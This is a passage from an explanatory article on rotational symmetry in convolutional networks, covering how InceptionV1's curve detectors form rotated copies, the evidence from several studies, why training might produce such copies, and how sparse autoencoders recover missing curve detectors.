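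| Full detector | From early 0° | From early 90° | From early 180° | From early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | B | C | D |
| 90° | ρD | ρA | ρB | ρC |
| 180° | ρ²C | ρ²D | ρ²A | ρ²B |
| 270° | ρ³B | ρ³C | ρ³D | ρ³A |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with every kernel rotated another quarter turn. The letter depends only on the difference between the two preferred orientations, a − b, and the number of quarter turns depends only on b. The sixteen kernels are therefore rotated copies of just four.

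In InceptionV1, the kernels on the diagonal are excitatory and those off the diagonal are inhibitory. Excitation between curve detectors with the same orientation and inhibition between those with opposite orientations both follow the tangent of the curve.

A small calculation shows how this works. The kernels below are 3×3, with invented weights. A connects equal orientations and C connects opposite ones.

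```
    A             ρA             C
 0  2  0       0  3  0       0 -2  0
-1  0  3       2  0  2       0  0 -3
 0  2  0       0 -1  0       0 -2  0
```

Suppose a curve bulges to the right, and the early 0° detector responds with 10 at three positions: above the centre, to its right and below it. The early detectors also respond weakly to opposite curves, so let the early 180° detector respond with 2 at the same positions, and let the other two early detectors respond with 0. The full 0° detector receives 10 × (2 + 3 + 2) = 70 through A and 2 × (−2 − 3 − 2) = −14 through C. With a bias of zero, the total is 56.

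Rotating the image a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the responses of 10 to the early 90° detector, at the positions left of, above and right of the centre. The responses of 2 move to the early 270° detector at the same positions. The full 90° detector receives both sets of responses through ρA and ρC, and its total is again 56.

Inhibition between opposite orientations may explain how the echo disappears between mixed3a and mixed3b. With the same numbers, before the turn, the full 180° detector receives 2 × (2 − 1 + 2) = 6 from the early 180° detector through ρ²A, and 10 × (−2 − 2) = −40 from the early 0° detector through ρ²C. The total is −34, which the ReLU sets to zero. Without the inhibition, the detector would respond with 6 to a curve that faces the wrong way.

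The real example is less general than the table. Olah and colleagues selected the four detectors because their clean weights and even spacing make the pattern easy to see. If all ten detectors in the family were evenly spaced, no four of them would be spaced evenly around the full circle. The four detectors show that the symmetry exists in this circuit, but not how closely the other six follow it.

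### Turning a 5×5 kernel by 36 degrees

Kernels, like images, can be rotated exactly on the grid only by multiples of 90 degrees, as *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also points out.

Rotating the kernel by 36 degrees, for instance, leaves only the central weight in place. The weight two steps to the right of the centre, at (2, 0), moves to about (1.62, 1.18). The kernel has no weight at that point, so a program that rotates the kernel has to divide the moved weight among the four nearest positions. With linear interpolation, (2, 1) gets 51% of it, (1, 1) gets 31%, (2, 2) gets 11% and (1, 2) gets 7%. The corner weight at (2, 2) moves to about (0.44, 2.79), which is outside the kernel.

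Other interpolation methods divide the weights differently. *Learning rotation invariant convolutional filters for texture classification* (2016) describes a network that rotates its filters with bicubic interpolation, which uses a larger neighbourhood. So there is no single correct 36-degree copy of a 5×5 kernel to compare with the learned one.

Training adjusts each detector's weights separately instead of interpolating them from another detector's, so it could produce weights that work better on the grid at 36 degrees than a blurred copy would. As with the wisps in the heatmaps, a slight mismatch between two learned kernels may therefore come from the grid rather than the features, unless the kernels are a quarter turn apart.

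### Oriented features from unoriented ones, and back

In the curve circuit, both the inputs and the outputs have orientations. In two simpler kinds of circuit, only the inputs or only the outputs do, so the kernels rotate as that one orientation changes.

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer are an example with unoriented inputs. Their orientation could have come from oriented neurons in the previous layer, or from placing unoriented features side by side. To find out which, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* looked at the weights from conv2d2.

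Most of the inputs to one detector, mixed3a:110, fell into two groups. One group excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, and the other did the reverse. All the detectors in the family had the same two groups of inputs, with the regions of excitation and inhibition at different angles. One group seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

The researchers checked this with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few parts. Here each part was a weighted group of input neurons and a spatial pattern. Two parts captured the arrangement. Drawn textures then confirmed that one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and that both mostly ignore orientation. For such an input c, the symmetry becomes

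K_{c→b}(u) = K_{c→b+t}(R_t u)

The input channel stays the same, and only the spatial pattern of its weights rotates. This also lets a family of rotated copies begin at the first layer, because the red, green and blue channels have no orientation.

One input, neuron conv2d2:181, doesn't fit neatly into the two-part description. It responds to a contrast between textures and already has a spatial structure. If mixed3a:70 used that structure, its weights from this neuron should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they look like the weights from the high-frequency group. The two-part description is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the circuit.

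The same two parts appear in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels before it computes these detectors, which might by itself produce a few clean groups, but similar parts also appear in networks without that step.

Circle detectors reverse the arrangement, because a circle looks the same at every angle. A circle detector in mixed3a gets its input from curve detectors in conv2d2, together with a more primitive circle detector. It needs a curve that bulges upwards above the centre, one that bulges to the right on the right-hand side, and so on around the ring. The rule is

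K_{a→c}(u) = K_{a+t→c}(R_t u)

where c is now the circle detector. When the image rotates, activity that was in the right-bulging detector to the right of the centre moves to the upward-bulging detector above it. The weight there is the same, so the circle detector's total doesn't change. Olah and colleagues found this pattern again between mixed3b and mixed4a, where larger curves form larger circles. They also found it for evolutes, their name for shapes whose curves face away from the middle.

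*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reached a compatible result with a different method. It removed connections from a network while trying to preserve one unit's responses to chosen images. In a unit that responds to parts of circles, responses to arcs at different rotations depended on different connections, while responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on the same ones. This is expected if the unit combines separate detectors for each orientation, but the method doesn't test whether the detectors' kernels are rotated copies.

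If neither side has an orientation, the kernel itself has to look the same after it rotates. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, found a clear example in a network whose first layer had only one filter. When they trained the network to classify greyscale photographs, the filter became almost circular. Its correlation with a standard circular filter from models of early vision was about 94%.

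| Input features | Output features | Rule for the kernels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoriented | Oriented | K_{c→b}(u) = K_{c→b+t}(R_t u) | High-low frequency detectors from textures |
| Oriented | Unoriented | K_{a→c}(u) = K_{a+t→c}(R_t u) | Circles from curves |
| Oriented | Oriented | K_{a→b}(u) = K_{a+t→b+t}(R_t u) | Full curves from early curves |
| Unoriented | Unoriented | K(u) = K(R_t u) | The single first-layer filter |

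### How closely do trained networks follow the rule?

The evidence for the curve circuit comes mostly from pictures of weights. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows these kernels as a single set of weights that combines two steps and leaves out the ReLU between them.

That ReLU could affect the symmetry. Suppose the displayed kernels satisfied the equation perfectly, but the neurons in the intermediate step weren't rotated copies of one another. Rotation would then mix their values in some other way, and the ReLU would generally not preserve the relation. The derivation above applies to the real calculation only if the intermediate neurons also transform properly or if the ReLU rarely changes their values, and we can't determine from the kernels alone whether either condition holds.

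The curve detectors also have many small weights from other neurons whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. Each might matter little, but together they could make one detector respond differently from another. To help readers check whether the examples were selective, the *Overview* shows the 50 neurons in the previous layer most strongly connected to any given neuron. This covers more than the selected diagrams but leaves out the weakest connections.

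Bökman and Kahl tested a similar rule across whole networks, using mirror images instead of rotations. They copied a trained network, flipped all the copy's kernels left to right, and reordered its channels to match the original's as closely as possible. They then averaged the two networks' weights. If the original followed the rule for reflections exactly, the reordered copy would be identical to it, and averaging would leave the weights unchanged.

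Averaging the weights of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with those of its mirror image lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points under one standard training method and 4.4 under another, after a correction for the weaker activations that averaging tends to produce. In earlier work, merging two separately trained ResNet-50s lowered accuracy by 20 points. The networks are therefore much closer to their own mirror images than to each other. But the networks were trained on mirrored photographs, and Bökman and Kahl did not test rotations, so these results can't be applied to the curve detectors.

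The average of all the kernels in a layer also gives a clue about rotation. If every family in the layer follows the equation, rotating the average kernel only reorders the kernels being averaged, so the result should look the same. In the small example above, A, ρA, ρ²A and ρ³A add up to a cross with 6 on each arm, although none of the four is symmetric under rotation.

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, looked for this kind of symmetry in several networks by measuring how much each layer's average kernel changes under the rotations and reflections of a square. In classifiers trained on ImageNet and other collections, the average kernels of most internal layers were highly symmetric, even though single neurons favoured particular directions. A network with random weights did not show this symmetry. It was much weaker in a network trained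 to count heads, and in some layers that skip positions, where uneven padding at the edges of the image distorts the kernels.

Rotated families produce a symmetric average, but unrelated features that happen to balance could too, so the symmetry is weaker evidence of rotated copies than it may seem. For example, detectors for the left side of one object and the right side of another could cancel each other's bias without being copies.

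Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked for rotated copies by comparing activations instead of weights. They rotated an image by quarter turns and, for each channel's response, searched the layer for the channel whose response to the original image, once rotated, matched it best. They also scored how little each channel's own response changed. In the early and middle layers of a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the matching score was much higher than the score for unchanged responses, so rotated features in different channels were more common than channels unaffected by rotation. The search favours this result because it picks the best match from all the channels, including the original one.

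These three studies make it likely that some form of the pattern extends beyond a few carefully chosen neurons. None of them measures how closely the kernels of the ten curve detectors satisfy the equation.

### Writing the curve circuit by hand

Olah and Cammarata also tested their understanding by writing a set of curve detectors themselves. In the workshop talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) called the result a "clean room" reimplementation. In software engineering, this means rebuilding a program from an explanation of how it works, without copying its code. Without any training, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending with curve detectors.

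The rotational symmetry makes such a program practical, because its author can write a rule for one orientation and reuse it at other angles. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial detectors with those of InceptionV1 by showing both networks drawn curves. The detectors' responses were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights. A description of a circuit can sound complete but omit something essential, and detectors built from it would then fail. The experiment shows that simple features, combined in rotated arrangements, are enough to detect curves and to reproduce much of the natural detectors' behaviour on drawings.

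The artificial version doesn't show that the original network contains nothing else. The artificial detectors handle colours and textures less well than the natural ones, so the small weights they omit may be important in photographs. Two networks can also give similar responses through different calculations. That is less of a worry here because the researchers based their design on what they had seen in InceptionV1, but comparing outputs can't rule it out.

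The artificial network also can't be used to measure how exact the learned symmetry is, because its own symmetry was designed. Measuring that would require changing InceptionV1 itself. Olah's talk reported a similar edit to another circuit. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A comparable experiment on curves could replace one detector's kernels with rotated kernels from another, a quarter turn away if possible, and measure how much the first detector's responses to photographs changed.

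## Why would a network that is trained only to name objects learn rotated copies?

InceptionV1 is trained only to name the object in a photograph. If this produces rotated copies, something about the photographs or the network must make the copies useful or easy to learn. No experiment has isolated the cause for the curve detectors. The evidence comes from experiments on other networks, in which researchers changed the images, the task or the architecture and measured the effect, and from proofs about which symmetries a ReLU layer can have.

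### Small curves and whole scenes

The simplest explanation is that photographs contain small curves at every orientation and that detecting them helps to name objects. Each curve detector covers only a limited range of angles, so a layer needs several to cover every orientation. Reviewing earlier work in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) say that a network without built-in rotation likewise needs separate edge filters for different orientations.

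This explains why the network learns many curve detectors, but not why they are rotated copies of each other. For them to be copies, curves at different orientations must also look alike apart from their angle and be about equally useful for naming objects. Rotating the best detector for one orientation then gives the best detector for another. If upward-bulging curves usually had a different radius or texture from sideways ones, training would tend to produce different detectors for them.

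Whole photographs are less symmetric than small patches of them, because people stand upright and the sky is at the top. If this explanation is right, rotated families should fade in later layers, which respond to larger parts of the picture. Olah and colleagues found that rotated families in InceptionV1 are common in the early layers and less prominent in the middle ones, where pairs of left-right mirror images become common. Examples are detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, and for a human on either side of an animal. These pairs fit the explanation too, because a mirrored photograph still looks natural, while an upside-down one usually doesn't.

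Mirror symmetry alone couldn't produce the curve family. A left-right flip changes a curve's orientation from θ to 180° − θ, so it swaps right-bulging and left-bulging curves and leaves upward-bulging ones unchanged. This could explain why the right-bulging and left-bulging detectors match each other, but not why they match the upward-bulging one.

The change with depth is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because later layers also take input from larger regions of the image and are closer to the output. Either difference could affect which families form.

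Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, propose that the mirror symmetry arises because many objects have matching left and right halves. The view of such an object from one side is roughly the mirror image of the view from the other, so a network that has to give both views the same name benefits from treating them alike.

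Researchers showed AlexNet three-dimensional objects from nine viewpoints and scored each layer on whether it responded similarly to mirrored views but differently to other views. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the score was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, which combines all positions. An untrained AlexNet did not show this jump. The scores were very similar when they replaced the fully connected layer with a plain average of each channel over all positions.

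That last result suggests that single channels respond alike to a view and its mirror image, because a pair of mirrored channels would swap their averages instead of keeping them. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about mirrored pairs, although pairs can be a step towards channels that respond alike to both views. In InceptionV1, for example, left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors combine into one that responds to heads facing either way. Standard training is another possible cause, because image classifiers in practice almost always train on randomly mirrored photographs, as Bökman and Kahl point out.

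### Turning the training images

If the orientations in the training images shape a network's features, rotating the images should change the features. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested this with straight edges. People and many animals distinguish small differences in angle best near vertical and horizontal, which are also the most common orientations in natural scenes. A network could have the same bias because of its training images or because its pixel grid is square.

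To separate these causes, the researchers trained four VGG-16 convolutional classifiers on each of three versions of ImageNet, one upright, one turned by 22.5 degrees and one turned by 45 degrees. They faded each picture into a grey surround so that its corners wouldn't matter, and left out the usual random mirroring, which would have changed the mix of orientations.

They measured how finely each layer distinguished angles with Fisher information. If a unit has the average response f(θ) to images with orientation θ, and its responses to those images have the variance v(θ), its Fisher information is

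FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ)

Fisher information is high where the average response changes steeply compared with its scatter. If the average response rises by 8 over 4 degrees and the variance is 16, the slope is 2 per degree and the Fisher information is 2²/16 = 0.25. The researchers added up these values over all the units in a layer.

In each group of networks, the information was highest near the orientations most common in that group's training images. The bias turned with the images, so the square grid can't be its main cause. The networks also had more narrowly tuned units for the common orientations. These effects appeared in the middle layers and grew with depth, though Henderson and Serences caution that this pattern may depend on their test images.

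This is good evidence that the mix of orientations in the training images influences which orientations neurons prefer. It doesn't show that neurons with different preferences are copies. The narrower tuning at common orientations departs from exact copying, since exact copies would all have the same tuning width. The study measured straight edges, and neither Henderson and Serences nor Olah and colleagues counted how often curves of the size that mixed3b detects occur at each angle. It is plausible that such curves are about equally common at all angles, but this still needs to be measured.

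### A lesson from turbulent flow

Fluid flow allows a more direct test of what happens when the data have less of a preferred direction. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to increase the resolution of coarse three-dimensional maps of turbulent flow fourfold. The flow ran between two walls, and its preferred directions were strong near the walls and much weaker in the middle of the channel.

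The researchers measured the equivariance error

|f(g·x) − g·f(x)|

which compares the output for a rotated input with the rotated output for the original. They averaged it over the 24 rotations that map a cubic grid exactly onto itself. The error fell as the number of training examples grew, and it fell faster for data from the middle of the channel. They call this implicit data augmentation, because the flow itself supplies similar structures at many orientations.

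| Training data, 1,500 examples | Prediction error | Equivariance error |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the channel | 0.0019 | 0.0034 |
| Middle, with random rotations added | 0.0017 | 0.0020 |
| Near the wall | 0.0057 | 0.017 |
| Near the wall, with random rotations added | 0.0057 | 0.0055 |

Without added rotations, the equivariance error was five times as large near the wall as in the middle. Part of that gap may arise because the task is harder near the wall, where the prediction error was three times as large. But adding random rotations cut the equivariance error near the wall by two thirds and left the prediction error unchanged. So the range of orientations in the data affects the equivariance error separately from the difficulty of the task.

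The equivariance error was also lower for small structures than for large ones. Small eddies have less of a preferred direction than large ones, much as small curves have less of one than whole scenes. McConkey and colleagues note that small eddies also carry less energy, which could lower the error by itself.

The comparison with image classifiers is limited because the laws of fluid motion require the correct output to rotate with the input, while naming an object in a photograph doesn't require this of hidden layers. The study also measured only the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show whether their equivariance came from rotated copies.

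### Why the ReLU favours copies

Even if the images lead a network to treat all orientations evenly, it could do so without copies. For example, it could represent a curve of strength a and orientation θ by the two numbers c = a cos θ and s = a sin θ. The ReLU is an obstacle to this because rotating the curve mixes c and s, while by the lemma only reordering and positive scaling commute with the ReLU.

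Bökman and Kahl give a short proof. Assume that ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x, where A and B are invertible matrices.

1. Let x be −1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest. The right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. This is possible only if that neuron's column in A has no negative entries.
2. Let x be 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest. The ReLU now changes nothing on either side, so A and B are equal.
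3. Suppose some row of A has two positive entries, p and q. Let the first of the two neurons be −q and the second p. On the left, the row gives −pq + pq = 0. On the right, the ReLU first removes the −q, and the row gives pq, which is positive. The two sides disagree, so each row has only one positive entry.

A quarter turn changes the pair (c, s) into (−s, c). The matrix for this turn has a negative entry, so step 1 rules it out. A 45-degree turn also fails because it mixes the two numbers.

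Four neurons can solve the problem for quarter turns by storing the positive and negative parts separately, as ReLU(c), ReLU(s), ReLU(−c) and ReLU(−s). A curve of strength 10 at 30 degrees gives the responses (8.7, 5, 0, 0), which become (0, 8.7, 5, 0) after a quarter turn. Each response has moved to the next neuron, so the four neurons are rotated copies of one another.

The lemma also implies that, if rotation acts linearly on the responses, a family of oriented neurons can be exactly equivariant to at most a finite set of rotations. When the image turns smoothly, the matrix that describes the change in responses must also change smoothly. But each row of that matrix can have only one positive entry, so a response can't move gradually from one neuron to another. Exact equivariance to every angle would therefore be possible only for neurons whose responses don't change with rotation.

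The lemma helps explain what form the symmetry takes, but not why the network becomes equivariant.

### When must the layers be equivariant too?

A classifier's output needs at most to be invariant, so we also need to know whether a symmetry of the output forces a symmetry on the layers inside. Bökman and Kahl proved that it does in some small networks. One of their results covers two-layer networks with a single output, as many hidden neurons as inputs, and an invertible first layer. If a group of linear transformations leaves the output of such a network unchanged, each transformation must rearrange the hidden neurons. A neuron that raises the output can't change places with one that lowers it. They proved a similar result for two-layer networks with invertible weights and an equivariant output.

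The function |x| is a simple example of how an invariant output can require copies. A network can compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Changing the sign of x swaps the activations of the two hidden neurons and leaves the sum unchanged.

The same function also provides a counterexample when the network has only one hidden neuron. An equivariant network can then only output zero, while a network that isn't equivariant can output ReLU(x), which is correct for every positive x and halves the average error if positive and negative inputs are equally likely. A network with few neurons may therefore do better to use them for something other than copies. Bökman and Kahl suggest that with textures such as elephant skin, which often appears at several angles in one photograph, a network might gain more from detecting additional textures than from detecting one texture at more angles.

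The counterexample probably applies less to curves than to textures. One curve detector might be enough to detect that a round object is present, since every full circle contains arcs at all orientations. But the circle detectors in InceptionV1 use arcs at particular places around a ring, and many objects have only part of a rounded outline. Nobody has tested whether the counterexample applies less to curves by limiting the number of neurons available to a curve family.

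### The argument from a mirrored twin

Bökman and Kahl conjecture, but do not prove, that most larger convolutional networks will be close to equivariant in every layer after training if mirrored images are as common as the originals.

The argument starts with two hypothetical networks. The second has the first's initial kernels flipped left to right, and it trains on the same images in the same order, but mirrored. Each training step changes the two networks in mirrored ways, so the second remains a mirror image of the first. Both are equally likely results of ordinary training, since the starting weights are random and mirrored images are as common as the originals.

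Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separately trained networks of the same design differ mainly in the order of their channels, and some experiments support this. If so, reordering a network's channels should nearly turn it into its own mirror image. Most of its features must then be symmetric or have a mirrored partner.

Bökman and Kahl say that the argument works equally well for quarter turns. But its main condition fails for ImageNet, because sideways photographs are much rarer than upright ones. Applying the argument to curve detectors would require a local version, in which only the small patches that early layers process look alike after a rotation. The argument doesn't include such a version. The signal that trains the early layers passes back through later layers, which process mostly upright objects.

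Researchers tested the conjecture for mirror images by averaging each network's weights with those of its reordered mirror image. For the convolutional network VGG11, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| Training of VGG11 | Share of accuracy lost after averaging |
|---|---|
| Without mirrored photographs | 5.0% |
| With mirrored photographs | 4.0% |
| With mirrored photographs and a penalty when their outputs differ from those for the originals | 0.2% |
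| With mirror equivariance built into every layer | 0.1% |

The penalty acts only on the output, yet it brought the whole network close to equivariance. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reduced the loss from 3.8% to 0.5%. But four versions of ResNet-50 trained without labels lost between 8% and 17%, even though their training also encouraged similar responses to mirrored photographs. So encouraging invariance isn't always enough to produce equivariant layers.

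### Does the task or the architecture make a difference?

Bruintjes and colleagues varied the task in the most relevant experiment on rotation. They used handwritten digits but left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, whose shapes would have introduced some rotational symmetry. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network, with 20 channels per layer, on three versions of the data. In one, the digits were upright. In another, they were turned by random multiples of 90 degrees and the network had to name only the digit. In the third, the network had to name both the digit and its rotation.

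They then applied their matching score, which for channel c is

max over c′ of S(f(g·X)_c, g·f(X)_c′)

Here X is an image, g is a rotation, and S measures the similarity between two feature maps. For S they used correlation rather than cosine similarity, which can be high just because two maps have large average values. They checked the method on a small handmade network whose filters were rotated copies, and it gave a perfect score, as it should.

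The scores for the three tasks hardly differed until the late layers, so the early layers had matching channels even when the network had seen only upright digits. This fits the explanation based on small curves, since the strokes of an upright digit run in many directions. But the scores alone don't show how much of the matching came from training, because the search picks the best match among 20 channels, and that match would be somewhat similar by chance.

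Bruintjes and colleagues also compared four convolutional classifiers with a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, another model that processes images as patches. All six were trained on ImageNet. The convolutional networks had higher rotation scores in their intermediate layers. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 (a later relative of InceptionV1) scored highest there but lowest at the output. So a network with rotated features in its intermediate layers doesn't necessarily give the same answer when an image is rotated.

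The six models also showed little correlation between rotation scores in the intermediate layers and accuracy on ImageNet. This is weak evidence against the idea that networks learn rotated copies because the copies improve accuracy, since six models is a small sample and the scores average over whole layers, which could hide a few useful families.

The experiments on data augmentation and network size measured translation equivariance. Random crops, which shift the picture, raised it in the middle and later layers, as did RandAugment, which applies a mixture of random image changes, but random mirroring did not. Narrower networks were more equivariant than wider ones in their intermediate layers, and Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that this is because a smaller network needs a more efficient representation.

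These results don't easily extend to rotation. Convolution already provides most of the equivariance to shifts, and the networks did not use different channels for different shifts, so a narrow network can keep this symmetry without using neurons for copies. For rotation it would need the copies, and the |x| example shows that having too few neurons can then hinder equivariance.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) covers many more models, but measures equivariance mainly at the output. The Lie derivative of a classifier is the rate at which its output changes as the image just begins to shift or rotate, so it is zero if the output is invariant. Across 410 classifiers, more accurate models had smaller equivariance errors for translation, with a similar trend for rotation. Model size, the amount of data and the training recipe had larger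 effects than an architectural change designed to reduce aliasing.

| Question | Translation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Are more accurate models more equivariant? | Yes at the output; some correlation in early and middle layers | Similar trend at the output for small rotations; little correlation in intermediate layers |
| Does transforming the training images help? | Random crops helped in the middle and later layers | Rotated digits made no clear difference before the late layers |
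| Are narrower networks more equivariant? | Yes, in intermediate layers | Not tested by Bruintjes and colleagues |
| Are convolutional networks more equivariant than transformers? | Yes in early and middle layers; not at the output for models of equal accuracy | Yes in intermediate layers |

The Lie derivative measures the effect of very small rotations, so it provides little evidence about curve families. A classifier could give the same answer when an image is rotated by one degree without having detectors for curves a quarter turn apart.

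### Must the network see every orientation?

A network might learn about rotation from some examples and apply what it learned to others. If so, seeing curves at a few angles could be enough to produce detectors for the other angles. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this kind of generalisation with whole digits.

Researchers rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all of them except the upright version of one digit, such as 5. A network that had learned rotation as a general rule should have recognised the upright 5. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Using more angles did help, because the missing view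 then lay closer to views the network had seen.

Their theory explains this for infinitely wide networks, which behave as if they compared each new image with their training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Such a network succeeds if, by this measure, different digits are far enough apart and the rotated versions of one digit are close enough together. But an upside-down 4 may be more similar to a 6 than to an upright 4, because the measure doesn't take into account that a rotation connects the two 4s.

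Convolutional networks that average each channel over all positions are a partial exception. The averaging guarantees that they generalise correctly to shifts, but not to rotations. Their errors on rotated digits were still remarkably low, though not zero. Perin and Deny speculate that these networks detect similarities in the local structure of rotated images. This would fit with the idea that small features are easier to match across orientations than whole objects.

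If the same limits apply to hidden features, the network has to learn each curve detector separately, from curves near that detector's own orientation. Any resemblance between the detectors would then depend on how similar the curves in the photographs are. However, Perin and Deny didn't examine individual neurons, and their theory assumes that the network's measure of similarity stays fixed throughout training, whereas InceptionV1 had to learn its curve detectors. They say that networks that learn features may be able to learn and generalise symmetries in at least some cases.

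## Why does the family have gaps?

Cammarata and colleagues found that the ten curve detectors of mixed3b together cover all orientations, but their radial tuning plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The detectors can cover these gaps because each responds to a fairly wide range of angles. The neuron they studied most closely responds to curves up to about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If the others are similar, two neighbours would have to be about 90 degrees apart for a curve midway between them to excite neither. In a smaller gap, the curve still excites both, but weakly.

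The gaps could simply be due to chance, because nothing in the training of InceptionV1 rewards even spacing. If ten preferred orientations fell on the circle at random, the largest gap would average

360° × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 105°

and in about a third of cases every gap would be smaller than 90 degrees. The family's full coverage is therefore only weak evidence that training spread the neurons out.

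Alternatively, the layer may have no real gaps. The ten detectors are among 480 neurons in mixed3b, and some of the others, alone or in combination, could respond to the curves that the ten cover poorly.

### What a gap does to equivariance

Equivariance requires that when a curve rotates, another neuron responds to it as the first one did. If the curve rotates to an orientation in a gap, the family has no neuron for that orientation.

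Suppose the ideal family of eight detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart, is missing the one for 90 degrees. Suppose also that each detector responds with 9 to a curve at its preferred orientation, with 2 to a curve 45 degrees away, and with 0 to curves further away. A curve at 0 degrees then produces responses of 2, 9 and 2, for a total of 13. After a quarter turn, the curve is at 90 degrees, and only the detectors for 45 and 135 degrees respond, with 2 each. The total falls to 4, but in the complete family it would have stayed at 13.

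Strictly speaking, losing this one neuron breaks the symmetry for every rotation except a full turn, because any other rotation would also move the gap. In practice, the loss affects only responses near the gap. If a curve turns from 180 to 225 degrees, for example, all three responses still shift to the correct neighbouring neurons.

Gaps also affect the next layer, where a circle detector receives less input from arcs whose orientations fall in a gap, unless its weights for those arcs are larger or other neurons supply the missing input.

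### Neurons that respond to two curves

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at two very different orientations. Olah and colleagues called them double curve detectors, and Cammarata and colleagues suggested that these neurons help fill the gaps.

A double curve detector could represent a single compound feature, such as a shape with a particular curve on each side. The alternative is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature, so each neuron helps represent several features. This works best for features that rarely occur together, because they seldom interfere with each other. Curves at two very different orientations are plausible candidates, since few places in a photograph contain both.

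For example, suppose that a left curve produces the responses (6, 3, 0) in three neurons and a right curve produces (6, 0, 3). The first neuron, a double curve detector, responds equally to both curves, but the three responses together distinguish them. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time could easily miss this and conclude that the layer had no detector for either curve.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons

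A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. Let x be the list of the layer's responses at one position in an image. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present,

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

and then uses these values to rebuild the original activity:

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each feature i has a direction d_i, which is a list of weights with one entry for each neuron. There are usually several times as many features as neurons. Training adjusts W, c, b and all the directions to make the following quantity small:

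‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its strength. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this penalty as a source of competition, since a feature's activity lowers the sum of the two terms only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

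The left curve from the example shows how the penalty can uncover superposition. Suppose every direction has length 1. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron needs activities of 6 and 3 to reconstruct (6, 3, 0), so the sum in the penalty is 9. A single feature that points along (6, 3, 0) gives an equally accurate reconstruction with a sum of only √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7. If left curves are common enough, training will therefore tend to give them their own feature, without anyone labelling them.

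### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton used this method on the network's first five layers. The layers mixed3a and mixed3b consist of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. For mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder only on the 5×5 branch, where earlier researchers had found most of the curve detectors. This autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

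The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions, such as those in the background, produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activity more often. Training passed through the data about 500 times, or 5 billion examples in total. The penalty multiplied each feature's activity by the length of its direction. Without this multiplication or some limit on the lengths, training could lower the penalty just by making the activities smaller and the directions longer.

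In the tests with drawn curves, some features responded almost exactly like the known curve detectors. Others responded most strongly to orientations between the ones those detectors prefer, and filled several of the gaps in the radial tuning plot.

The autoencoder also split up a double curve detector, neuron 359 in mixed3b. Of the three features with the largest weights on this neuron, one responded to left curves, one to right curves and one still to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the left and right features rose.

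The rise is more informative than the fall, because a stronger L1 penalty tends to lower activations. We would expect the opposite result if the neuron mainly detected both curves at once. If the responses from the example add up, the two curves together produce (12, 3, 3). Separate left and right features would need a total activity of 13.4 to rebuild this, but a single compound feature would need only 12.7. If the two curves often appeared together, a stronger penalty should have favoured the compound feature.

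This is good evidence that the branch's activity distinguishes left curves from right ones, but it doesn't show that the network uses the distinction. Later layers might treat neuron 359 as a sign that either curve is present and ignore the differences in the other neurons. The autoencoder could still separate the two curves, because it learns only from the layer's activity, not what later layers do with it.

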